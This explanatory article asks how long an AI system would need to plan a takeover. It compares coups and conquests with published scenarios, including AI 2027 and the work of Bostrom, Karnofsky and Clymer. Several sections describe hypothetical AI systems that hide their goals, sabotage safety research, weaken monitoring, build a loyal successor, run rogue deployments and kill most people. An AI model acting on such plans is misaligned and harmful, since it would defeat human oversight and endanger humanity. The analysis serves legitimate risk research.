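# The planning horizon an AI system would need to attempt takeover

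## What is a planning horizon, and why might a takeover need one?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. A planning horizon measures how far ahead an undertaking reaches. Accounts of takeover usually describe a long project in which AI systems would have to hide their aims, gather money and computing power, get past the people trying to stop them, and then hold on to what they had gained. A common reassurance is that no present AI system could sustain such a project. Whether that is true depends on how long the project would be and on what "long" means, since at least five different quantities are called planning horizons.

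### What counts as a takeover

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales uses "takeover" only for cases where AI systems actively seize power and humanity loses power as a result. This excludes cases where a group of people use AI to seize power for themselves, or where AI makes the world so complex that people slowly lose control of it without any system seizing power. Either could be a disaster, but neither helps much in working out how far ahead an AI must plan, because people can do the planning in the first case and the second needs no plan.

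Bales then separates three things humans could lose. Under *domination*, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. Under *incapacitation*, people lose the means to build decent lives, such as food, shelter and social ties. Under *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Lasting control over humanity's future is closest to disenfranchisement and would be hard to achieve. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is speculative.

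The word "lasting" matters as much as "control". Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the standard statement of the case for worry, has a separate premise for each. One is that AI systems will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage. The other is that some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. An AI system could do that much damage without permanently disempowering humanity. Any estimate of the horizon therefore has to include consolidation, the period after a seizure of power when the new holder secures it.

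Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control", which is broader than takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February 2026, applies it to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report distinguishes an active form, where systems undermine human control, from a passive one, where people come to rely on AI too heavily to steer it. Takeover belongs to the active form. Other definitions are looser, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the discussion as "diverse and divided". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) counts control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. A merely erratic system could meet that definition without any plan, so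 evidence about loss of control in this sense can't settle how much planning a takeover needs.

### Five meanings of "planning horizon"

Building a house is a long project by anyone's standards, but the answer to "how long?" changes with the thing one measures.

| Meaning | What it measures | For a house |
|---|---|---|
| Step count | The number of dependent actions, at a stated level of detail | Four (foundations, walls, roof, fittings), or tens of thousands if every brick counts |
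| Elapsed time | Calendar time from the first preparation to the outcome | Two years from buying the plot to moving in |
| Task length | The time a skilled human would need to do the same work | Two years for a small house, ten for a large one |
| Lookahead | How many steps ahead the agent works out before acting | The jobs for the coming week |
| Goal horizon | How far into the future the agent cares about the results | Friday's wages for a labourer, thirty years for the owner |

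A builder can spend two years building a house while planning only a week at a time. Each Monday she looks at what is standing, orders materials and decides who does what until Friday. Her planning horizon is about a hundredth of the project's length. This works partly because the architect's drawings and the obvious order of work (no roof before the walls) supply the long-range plan, and partly because she can fix most mistakes the following week.

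Task length can also differ from elapsed time. If a large house takes ten person-years to build, a crew of ten can finish it in one year. But two hundred people could not finish it in eighteen days, because concrete has to set and the roofers have to wait for the bricklayers. Adding people speeds up work that can be done in parallel, but not steps that each depend on the one before.

Goal horizon differs from the other horizons because it concerns motive. A labourer who thinks no further than Friday's pay may lay foundations that last a century. The owner may want the house for her grandchildren without knowing how to mix mortar. An AI system "cares" about a result, in the sense used here, if the result or a prediction of it affects which action the system selects, whether or not the system has feelings.

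Researchers who study AI agents (language models that choose actions, observe the results and choose again) face the same ambiguity. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run contained 98 actions and lasted 22 minutes, but it made only two changes to anything outside the agent, and both were mistakes. Wang and colleagues hold that no single step count can settle whether such a task is long. They call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on remembering where things stand, keeping dependent steps in order, or recovering from errors over repeated interactions.

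They also distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon of a particular run. Repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. The recorded length of any seizure of power, human or fictional, likewise includes blunders and idle waiting, so a more competent attempt might have been much shorter.

Task length is the easiest of the five to misread, because it is measured in hours. The best-known measurements of AI agents are measurements of task length. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines an agent's "time horizon" in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the time humans take to complete the tasks on which the agent has a given chance of success, such as 50%. It does not measure how long the agent can run unattended. METR also points out that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand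 people could take one each. Similarly, a takeover that could be split neatly into day-long jobs would not be a long task in this sense, however much work it involved in total.

### How the horizon enters the argument for danger

Carlsmith's argument starts from a kind of AI system with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. The other two are more specific preconditions, and they involve planning.

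*Agentic planning* means that the system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A thermostat doesn't do this, and neither does a language model that writes a business plan on request, unless it writes the plan to choose its own actions. *Strategic awareness* means that the model the system plans with is good enough to predict what gaining or keeping power over people would lead to. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans well, but it models only the game. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people turning it off.

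Power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans and understands what power would do for it will tend to find plans that involve gaining power. If its objectives conflict with what its designers intended, those plans may set it against the people in charge. The system needs both abilities, because it has to recognize that power would help and then act on that knowledge. Carlsmith presents the link between these abilities and power-seeking as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might produce systems that plan towards bad objectives but never consider plans that involve seizing power.

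None of this specifies how long the horizon must be, and two statements of the argument differ on whether a long horizon belongs in it at all. Carlsmith says agentic planning does not presuppose long-term objectives, and he allows for a system that plans only when given a task, or that plans a single action. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, lays out much the same argument but includes the precondition that some AI systems "pursue goals consistently over long time periods".

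Part of the disagreement is about which horizon they mean. Carlsmith's precondition concerns how a system picks its actions, while Hadshar's concerns how long it sticks to a goal. Later in the 2021 report, Carlsmith does consider time, and calls systems with long-term objectives the most paradigmatically dangerous. They have longer to gain power and use it, and more reason to accept a disadvantage now, such as having to behave well until someone deploys them. But Carlsmith also warns in the same passage that an extremely capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time, and that a time span short enough to be safe today may not stay safe. In later work, Carlsmith makes an adequate temporal horizon an explicit condition.

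### From horizon to safety

One reassuring argument is that a takeover requires a planning horizon of at least a certain length, and that present AI systems fall short of it and so cannot take over yet, whatever their goals. This conclusion no longer follows if the required horizon is actually short, or if a system can work around that requirement.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judges that loss of control would probably take long autonomous operation and complex plans with many steps. It states that "Long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible". The agents it reviewed consistently failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to surprises. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August, also calls current capabilities insufficient for loss of control, but it cites the February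 report for that judgement, so it is not a separate assessment.

One problem with relying on the report at the end of 2026 is that it came out in February. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models were quickly gaining the abilities that matter for AI research, and that those abilities were getting harder to measure. METR had already warned in May that its tasks could not give reliable time horizons above 16 hours. Such judgements are also more confident than the evidence warrants. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that a power-seeking AI would need, including agency and strategic deception. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study scored well on whether its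 findings would carry over to real deployment, and the systems tested dated from mid-2025 or before. The weakness of this evidence is not a strong reason to think that AI systems lack these properties.

METR tested this more directly in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR found it plausible that they could start a small one, but not that they could make it highly robust, and expected the robustness to increase substantially within months. As the reassurance would predict, the agents seemed more able to start a deployment than to make it last. It's less clear that a short horizon was the reason, because the result would have been the same if the agents were not good enough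 at evading security.

A deeper difficulty is that the two halves of the reassurance can easily use different meanings of "horizon". "Taking over a country takes years, and AI agents can only manage a day or so of work" compares elapsed time with task length, and most of those years may be spent waiting. A valid comparison would use the task length of the hardest part of a takeover that can't be split into smaller pieces. Nobody has measured that directly for takeover as a whole. METR mostly gets its task lengths by timing people who complete the task, and nobody has ever completed this one.

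The reassurance is partly right, because a single real shortfall is enough to stop a takeover if it is in something the takeover requires. For example, an AI system that can plan very far ahead but doesn't care about anything as far off as next month won't attempt a ten-year plan.

### Ability, motive or a substitute

There are two straightforward ways for a system to meet the requirement. It might have long-range *ability*, meaning it can complete a large, complicated project, or long-range *motive*, meaning it gives a distant result enough weight to accept sacrifices and risks now. The classic picture of takeover assumes both. A system with only the ability could take over but would have no reason to, and one with only the motive would try and get caught.

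The third way is to use a substitute for one or the other, as the people building the house already do. The builder reassesses the work every Monday instead of following a long plan. The crew has ten people working at once instead of one person working for ten years. The labourers have weekly goals instead of a thirty-year one, though somebody has to set those goals so that the work adds up to a house. Carlsmith describes an AI version in which four systems together do the strategic planning of a chief executive: one proposes plans, another predicts earnings, another predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and the last breaks the plan into jobs. Together they plan to maximise the company's long-term earnings, even though none of them needs to be trying to do so.

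Opportunity may be the most troublesome substitute, because it can stand in for both ability and motive. Carlsmith observes that most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, though they will never devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company. Similarly, a grab for power takes less foresight and patience when the power is easier to reach. Bales describes a possible future in which people have already put AI systems inside military and economic systems, so humans would have taken many of the steps on the AI's behalf before any takeover began.

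## How long have human seizures of power taken?

The closest precedents for an AI takeover are human takeovers of single states and empires, since no person or group has ever controlled the whole world. How long these took depends on which phases are counted. *Preparation* runs from the first known step towards taking power to the first open move. *Seizure* runs from that move until the old rulers no longer command the state, or until the attempt collapses. *Consolidation* runs from the end of a successful seizure until no rival has a realistic chance of reversing it, and the date when that happens is often a matter of judgement.

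| Case | Preparation | Seizure | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 18 Brumaire 1799 | Months of plotting by Sieyès; Bonaparte reached Paris 24 days before | 2 days, 9–10 November | New constitution in December 1799; Bonaparte consul for life in August 1802 |
| Petrograd 1917 | Bolshevik leaders voted for an uprising on 23 October, two weeks before | About 2 days, 6–8 November | About 5 years of civil war |
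| Germany 1933 | 8 years of mostly electoral politics after Hitler refounded the Nazi party in 1925 | 52 days, 30 January–23 March | About 16 months, to August 1934 |
| Chile 1973 | Months of plotting by officers; Pinochet joined days before | 1 day, 11 September | Pinochet president by December 1974; new constitution in 1980 |
| Munich 1923 (failed) | Weeks of agitation; a final plan made in days | Under a day, 8–9 November | None |
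| Moscow 1991 (failed) | At least two weeks of planning in the KGB | 3 days, 19–21 August | None |
| Turkey 2016 (failed) | Disputed | One night, 15–16 July | None |
| South Korea 2024 (failed) | Months, according to prosecutors | About 6 hours, 3–4 December | None |
| Mexico, Cortés | 4 months fitting out ships in Cuba | 28 months, April 1519–August 1521 | Decades of further campaigns |
| Peru, Pizarro | 8 years of expeditions and lobbying from 1524 | 1 year, November 1532–November 1533 | 39 years, to 1572 |
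| Bengal, East India Company | Over 150 years as a trading company; weeks of plotting | 1 day of battle, 23 June 1757 | 8 years to win the right to tax Bengal; 92 years to control most of India |

In seven of the eight seizures from within, the open phase lasted three days or less. Germany is the exception because Hitler took office legally, then spent seven weeks turning a chancellor's limited powers into the power to make laws without parliament. A decree on 28 February suspended civil liberties, an election on 5 March gave the Nazis and their allies a majority, and the Enabling Act followed on 23 March. In principle, President Hindenburg could still have dismissed Hitler until Hindenburg died in August 1934.

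The figures in the preparation column are much less certain because they depend on what counts as preparation. Brumaire took three weeks to prepare, or three years if Bonaparte's victories in Italy count. Those victories made him useful to Sieyès, one of the five directors then governing France, but Bonaparte didn't win them in order to overthrow the government. Similarly, Pinochet had commanded the Chilean army for 19 days when it attacked the presidential palace, but the army was more than a century old.

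Recent coups have been just as quick. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (2023) reconstructs eleven attempts between August 2020 and November 2022, some of them almost hour by hour. In Mali on 18 August 2020, soldiers mutinied at a base ten miles from the capital, detained the president by evening, and had his resignation on television around midnight. In Niger the following March, an air force unit attacked the presidential palace at about 3 a.m. and fled after half an hour of gunfire, and the capital looked normal by 10 a.m. Mali's new rulers took longer to secure their power. The junta accepted a nominally civilian government under foreign pressure, and the junta's leader, Colonel Assimi Goïta, ousted the interim president in a second coup nine months after the first.

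### What the coup datasets count

Famous cases are a poor sample, but political scientists have compiled lists that include obscure ones. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt counts as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. Moscow 1991 therefore counts as a failure, although the plotters deposed Gorbachev for three days. South Korea 2024 would not count as a coup attempt, because it was the sitting president who was seizing extra power.

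Using this definition, Powell and Thyne found 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* uses the same definition and counts 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, across more than 12,000 country-years. That is about one attempt every 25 years per country.

Totals differ between lists because the lists define coups differently. *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced the Colpus dataset, which adds who carried out each coup and what they wanted. Colpus separates coups that change the whole regime from those that only replace its leader, and lists 222 attempts in Africa alone between 1946 and 2022. The largest registry, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, contains 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026. The Cline Center found 47 of these by going through Colpus, so even specialists' lists can miss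 dozens of events.

The success rate also depends on whether conspiracies are counted. The Cline Center's total consists of 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies, which gives a success rate of 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them. The true rate for plots must be lower still, since plotters who quietly gave up usually left no record. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours altogether, partly because large news organisations often miss them and partly because governments invent them to justify repression. The datasets are therefore fairly good evidence about seizures of power but very weak evidence about the preparation for them.

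The success rate of one half also comes from plotters who chose when to act. Failure can mean prison, exile or death, so plotters rarely move without some assurance that they will win. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how an attempt would go at an arbitrary time or place. Only 12 of the 457 attempts in Powell and Thyne's dataset took place in Europe, and the African countries with recent coups were disproportionately poor and had often had coups before. An AI system seeking control over all of humanity would also have to deal with rich and stable states, for which there is little data.

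Surviving for seven days also doesn't amount to lasting control. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* finds that leaders who took power by coup kept it for about 5.4 years on average. Leaders who already held office and extended their power illegally lasted about 10.8 years afterwards. Starting in office seems to help leaders keep power as well as take it, though the comparison doesn't show that it causes the longer tenure.

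### Why the decisive phase is short

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing power* offers the best-developed explanation, based on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Earlier writers treated coups as battles, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or as elections, which the side with more support among officers wins. Singh treats them as coordination games, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Officers mostly want to be on the winning side, and the side that most of them join wins.

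Suppose, using invented numbers, that a colonel prefers the government. Siding with the government is worth 3 to her if it wins, siding with the plotters is worth 2 if they win, and being on the losing side is worth 0. Let *p* be her estimate of the probability that the rest of the army will back the coup. Joining the coup is then worth 2*p* and staying loyal is worth 3(1 − *p*), so she joins once *p* rises above 0.6. For a colonel who prefers the plotters, the 3 and the 2 are swapped, so she joins once *p* rises above 0.4. An army made up entirely of loyalists will therefore go over to the plotters if everyone puts *p* at 0.7, and an army of sympathisers will stay in barracks if everyone puts it at 0.3.

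Coups are fast because every unit that visibly picks a side changes *p* for all the others, so an evenly divided army tends not to stay divided for long. Plotters try to push *p* up at the start by capturing the broadcasting station and announcing that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", a phrase quoted in a review in Australian Outlook. Delay hurts the plotters because it gives the other side time to contradict the announcement. The losers also tend to give up early because, as Orbach (2017) explains in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, both sides want to rule the country and would rather not ruin it in a civil war.

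The 1991 Moscow coup is Singh's hardest case because it failed even though the top of the armed forces supported it. By his account, Boris Yeltsin's camp persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, and cancelled the assault on the parliament building at the last moment.

Orbach accepts much of this but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of the eight attempts Singh studied in depth took place in Ghana, and the dataset leaves out everything before 1950. In Berlin in July 1944, the plotters kept assuring officers that the whole army was with them, but few believed it once they knew Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to crush the rebellion. The Turkish rebels of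 2016 broadcast from a captured television station, which should have helped them under Singh's theory, but President Erdoğan answered through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that whether a message convinces soldiers may depend on whether they already doubted the government's legitimacy.

These objections only slightly weaken Singh's explanation of why coups are quick. But they imply that some of what a coup requires develops long before it begins, because what an officer believes during the coup depends on loyalties that took years to form. An AI system with no rank or followers could not expect soldiers to assume that other soldiers would obey it.

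### Can a small outside force do it quickly?

Conquerors start outside the state they want to take, which makes them a closer match for an AI system with no official position. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay for AI Impacts, uses these three conquerors to argue that an AI could take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo notes that he is not a historian.

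Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and set out to conquer an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European troops, captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, against enemies who sometimes had more cannon than he had. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with only a modest edge in technology and in diplomatic and strategic skill can sometimes take over a huge region quickly, even if it knows little about the region beforehand and its members fight one another.

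*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a later talk by Kokotajlo, describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you, a mechanism that resembles Singh's. A would-be ruler offers a better rallying point than rivals do, wins a small fight, gains allies from it and uses them in the next one. Kokotajlo puts the share of native allies in Cortés's army at 98%. The process takes longer than a coup because each round requires marching, fighting and bargaining, and because gains can be lost. Cortés held the Aztec emperor hostage within seven months of reaching the coast near Veracruz, but he lost the capital the following summer and needed another year to retake it.

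Kokotajlo describes Afonso as completing his plan between 1506 and 1513, but Afonso failed to capture Aden in 1513 and secured Hormuz only in 1515.

The main objection, which Matthew Barnett raised in the discussion under AI Impacts' essay, is that smallpox and other Old World diseases destroyed the American empires, far more than technology or cunning did. Kokotajlo replied that even a 90% loss of strength would have left the conquistadors vastly outnumbered. Barnett argued that a society that loses 90% of its people hardly exists as a society, because its chain of command collapses. They therefore disagree about whether disease reduces a state's power roughly in proportion to the deaths or destroys its ability to coordinate. Barnett's assumption is the more natural one on Singh's view of how power works.

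The timing of the epidemics differed between conquests. Smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had entered their capital and seized the emperor. It killed Cortés's allies as well as Aztecs, but it also killed the next emperor before the final siege. In Peru, an epidemic had killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off the civil war that he exploited. Afonso had no such help from disease, though Barnett answers that he took trading ports, not civilisations. Kokotajlo at first added the caveat "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew it after reading three history books. The caveat still seems right for Peru, because Pizarro's one-year seizure relied on a war he had not started.

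The other large objection is local politics. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the peoples of Mexico were rivals who looked for allies against whichever local power was strongest. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to want the Aztecs beaten and supplied much of the force that beat them, so "500 men conquered Mexico" leaves out most of the conquerors. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that a newcomer can win by recruiting. It also means that the rivalries had been building long before the newcomer began its takeover.

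Failed expeditions are easy to forget. Kokotajlo guesses that half a dozen to a dozen Spanish parties wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or similar causes. Cortés and Pizarro nearly ended the same way.

### What the cases can bound for an AI

A historical case can show that a phase could be completed that quickly from the same starting position, but not that it must take that long. The conquest of Bengal, for example, was limited by the speed of sailing ships, and letters between Calcutta and London took about half a year each way.

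The analogy with AI is weakest at the starting position. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) found in *Coup leaders* that most coup leaders are soldiers, and that high-ranking officers are the largest group among them. Singh's data suggest that the chance of success rises with the leader's rank. These people took over armies, ministries and habits of obedience that others had spent generations building. Brumaire, Petrograd and Chile therefore put an upper limit of about two days on the seizure phase for someone who can already turn a large part of a state's armed forces, but not on the time an AI system would need to reach that position.

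Germany is the most useful single case for consolidating power, because every stage has a date. Hitler went from legal appointment to unchecked power in about 18 months. That is an upper bound for someone who starts as head of government with a mass party and a private army. Unlike an AI system that had just escaped from a laboratory, one that people had put in charge of large parts of a government might start from a similar position.

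The four failures show how long an attempt can take to fail. In Seoul, the president declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m., and 190 members of parliament had voted it down by about 1 a.m. An AI attempting something similar might have only a few hours to notice and correct a mistake. A quick seizure of power can therefore require a lot of planning beforehand, even if the preparation takes only a few weeks.

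The conquests are better evidence of how long an outsider would need. Cortés took less than three years from his first preparations in Cuba to the fall of the Aztec capital, so a newcomer who finds willing allies can both prepare for and carry out a seizure of power in that time. Pizarro took nine years, eight of them spent preparing. Neither case usefully bounds the time needed for consolidation, since Spanish control of Peru was incomplete until 1572, and distance and fighting among the conquistadors contributed a lot to the delay.

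None of these cases involved taking over the whole world. A coup leaves some 190 other states in place, most of them willing to deal with whoever wins. A full takeover would have to subdue those states or make them irrelevant. The East India Company comes closest of the eleven to an actor that kept expanding from one state to the next. It won the decisive battle for Bengal in a day, largely because it had arranged for the ruler's commander to hold back his troops, but it took until 1849 to control most of India.

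## How many steps and how much time do AI takeover scenarios assume?

The only cases of world takeover available to study are invented scenarios. Researchers have published several, and they differ widely on how long a takeover would take. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one of the fastest, in which a system becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than people at every intellectual task, within weeks and then takes irreversible control in hours. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* is at the slow extreme and suggests that a system that never ages could stay hidden for longer than people normally plan. The best-known scenarios fall in between or give no dates.

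### The main scenarios

The basic scenario comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which divides a takeover into four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, human researchers do most of the work of building an AI that can improve its own design. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the AI does most of that work itself and becomes "strongly superintelligent" (quoted in a reader's 2020 summary of the book). In the covert preparation phase, the AI plans how to achieve its long-term goals and may hide its intentions so that its programmers don't shut it down. The overt implementation phase begins once the AI is strong enough not to need secrecy. Because the AI becomes superintelligent before it makes its plan, the poor planning of present systems is not an objection to Bostrom's scenario.

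Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) does not assume superintelligence. Its AI systems are only about as capable as skilled humans, but there are hundreds of millions of them, and companies use them throughout the economy because they are profitable. For most of the story they behave well and wait. At some point they acquire a "headquarters", meaning property and servers that people can't easily shut down. Human allies might rent it for them, or they might take over a company's machines while appearing to do their jobs. They build strength there until they can overpower everyone else.

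*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, has by far the most dates. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which by September 2027 is a better AI researcher than any human. Agent-4 has its own goals, and it designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve them instead of the company's. Agent-5 wins the trust of the company and the US government by the end of the year. In the "race" ending, Agent-5 then directs a huge industrial build-up and makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. A joint successor replaces them both and kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. *AI 2027* also has a "slowdown" ending, in which humans stay in control.

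In two other scenarios from 2025, the AI creates a need for its own help. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* gives its length in the title. In Lifland's rough recollection of it in AXRP's episode *50* (2026), the AI causes a deadly epidemic and then protects only the countries that agree to help it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recounts the story in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which a superintelligent AI secretly causes a health crisis so that people will turn to it for cures.

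*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes takeovers planned by humans. Ordinary plotters need soldiers and officials to go along with them, which is why the beliefs of Singh's colonels mattered so much. A leader whose army and civil service consisted of obedient AI systems would need far fewer people to agree. Someone could also build secret loyalties into AI systems before a government started using them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) distinguishes a misaligned AI that might disempower humanity for its own ends from an aligned AI that could give whoever controls it the means to do so.

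*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without anyone planning a takeover. In its scenario, companies, governments and cultural institutions replace people with AI one decision at a time, because AI does the work better or more cheaply. Institutions have looked after people partly because they needed people's labour and consent. Once institutions need neither, people lose the means to steer them. Neither this process nor a human coup is a takeover in the sense used here, so both serve only as contrasts.

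| Scenario | Stages | Elapsed time | Who does the work | What must stay hidden, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-led research, self-improvement, covert preparation, open action | Not given | Human researchers, then the AI | The AI's intentions, until people can't stop it |
| Karnofsky | Spread through the economy, a safe base, attack | Not given | Companies, then many AI systems and some human allies | The AI systems' intentions, throughout the spread; the base could be partly visible |
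| *AI 2027*, race ending | Five (set out below) | About 4 months to control, nearly 3 years to the end | Hundreds of thousands of AI copies, officials, human labourers, then robots | The AI's goals, for nearly 3 years, although staff find warning signs in the first month |
| Clymer | Attack, then bargaining | 2 years | The AI, then countries that accept its terms | Preparations, until the attack |
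| Yudkowsky and Soares | Search for a route to power, a crisis, dependence on AI | However long dependence takes | The AI, then people who need its help | The AI's part in the crisis, while people rely on it |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No distinct stages | Open-ended | People and institutions, for ordinary reasons | Nothing |
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | Gaining control of AI systems, then a coup | Not fixed | Human plotters plan, AI systems carry out | The plot and any built-in loyalties, until the coup |

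Secrecy in *AI 2027* is much less complete than the table might suggest. In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find that Agent-4 seems to be sabotaging safety research and thinks about deception and takeover at odd moments. They write a memo, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*. The AI's plan survives this exposure because people choose to take the risk. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, mainly because a Chinese rival is two months behind. The slowdown ending branches off from this vote.

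### Five stages or five thousand tasks

The race ending of *AI 2027* divides fairly naturally into five stages.

| Stage | Dates | Some of the jobs inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Build a loyal successor | September–November 2027 | Learn how its own goals work, design Agent-5, explain away suspicious results |
| Win trust | November–December 2027 | Reassure the oversight committee, build impressive prototypes, advise officials, weaken the monitoring |
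| Build an industrial base | 2028–2029 | Persuade the military, set up special economic zones, design factories, instruct workers, make robots |
| Merge with the Chinese AI | 2028–2029 | Strike a bargain, design a joint successor and its chips, persuade both governments, replace the old chips |
| Remove human control for good | 2030 | Get permission to expand, build over human areas, kill most people |

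Each of these jobs contains many smaller ones. *AI 2027* splits the first, in which Agent-4 learns how its own goals work, into four parts. Agent-4 studies tiny neural networks, uses the results to find better algorithms, works out which methods still work on large networks, and applies those to itself. The first part alone involves huge numbers of small experiments, and somebody or something has to design, run and interpret each one. The other jobs also break down into many steps. Replacing the old chips means manufacturing new ones, delivering them to every data centre, installing and testing them, and letting foreign inspectors check the result. Reassuring a committee means finding out what each member worries about, preparing evidence on each worry, and answering follow-up questions. A single factory needs a site, power, machinery, materials and trained workers before it can make anything.

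If each stage contained ten jobs, each job ten tasks, and each task ten actions, the same takeover would have 5, 50, 500 or 5,000 steps, depending on how finely it was divided. Other papers use much larger steps. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) covers everything from the first self-improving AI onwards in a few numbered steps. In the fourth, the AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. Most of what happens in *AI 2027* between November 2027 and the end of 2029 fits within that step.

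The same takeover can be described as five steps or as thousands, depending on the level of detail. Anyone who multiplies success rates across steps has to use a rate for steps of the chosen size, since an AI might succeed at 99% of single actions but a much smaller share of whole stages.

Counting every task also exaggerates the difficulty, because most tasks don't depend on one another. The fictional robot factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, but building each robot doesn't depend on having built the one before. The five stages aren't a strict sequence either, since the AI bargains with its Chinese counterpart while the factories are growing. A step count should measure the longest chain of dependent stages, which has roughly four: building a successor, gaining trust, expanding industry and removing humans.

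### What sets the pace

The timetable in *AI 2027* depends first on how quickly AI systems become more capable. The scenario allows nine months, from March to December 2027, to get from an AI that matches the best human coders to a superintelligence. The authors thought progress could plausibly be five times slower or faster, so that the year's progress would take five years or about ten weeks. Their estimates have since become slower. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median of two years for a similar stretch and an 80th percentile of around ten years. In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, changed its forecasting model to include the time needed to train each improved system, which made very fast progress less likely in the model.

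*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that evidence of AI systems helping with research doesn't establish that a research process could keep improving AI with little human direction. It considers this stronger possibility uncertain because of AI's limits on long, complex tasks. If that is right, scenarios with self-improvement still require long-range ability, but they require it earlier, when the AI does AI research. It then matters less whether the same AI could have planned a takeover from the start.

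Physical production accounts for most of 2028 and 2029. At first, Agent-5 could not survive without people to run the power stations and make the chips, so it needs robots that can replace them. *AI 2027* puts the robot economy's doubling time at about a year if it had to grow alone, and less while it can trade with humans. The human economy doubles about every twenty years, while a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. The length of the buildup depends heavily on the doubling time. Growing a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling a year but 20 months at one every two months.

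In Clymer's scenario, as Lifland describes it, the AI avoids much of this wait. It doesn't have to become self-sufficient before it attacks, because it can bargain with the surviving countries and people will keep the power stations running for it. But it still depends on humans who know what it has done.

*AI 2027* gives Agent-5 about two months for persuasion, from its deployment in November to the end of the year. This short timeline doesn't rely on extraordinary persuasive power. *AI 2027* claims the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because the oversight committee had already decided that things were probably fine. The speed depends more on how quickly institutions will hand over decisions. Military bureaucracy is still slowing the adoption of AI in late 2026, but by 2028 generals are letting AI run weapons without human approval,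 and fear of China has to account for nearly all of that change.

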